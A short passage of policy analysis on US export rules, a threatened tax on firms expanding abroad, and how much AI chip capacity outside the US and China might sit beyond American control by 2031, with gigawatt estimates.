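In late 2026, the November rule and the export program help American companies expand abroad, but President Trump is threatening to tax those that do. A tax would not necessarily enlarge the remainder. Europe 2031 points out that chip makers are already producing close to their maximum, wherever the chips go. If Microsoft canceled a site in Finland and used the same chips in Texas, the remainder would not change. It would grow only if the chips went to a foreign operator instead.

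The growth of the remainder therefore depends mainly on how many chips non-American operators can obtain, and less on where American companies build. Outside China, the remainder in 2031 would be about 30 gigawatts larger if US companies ran a quarter of the capacity than if they ran three quarters. China's forecast capacity is about 55 gigawatts, nearly twice that difference, and no policy on cloud operators elsewhere would make it subject to a US order.
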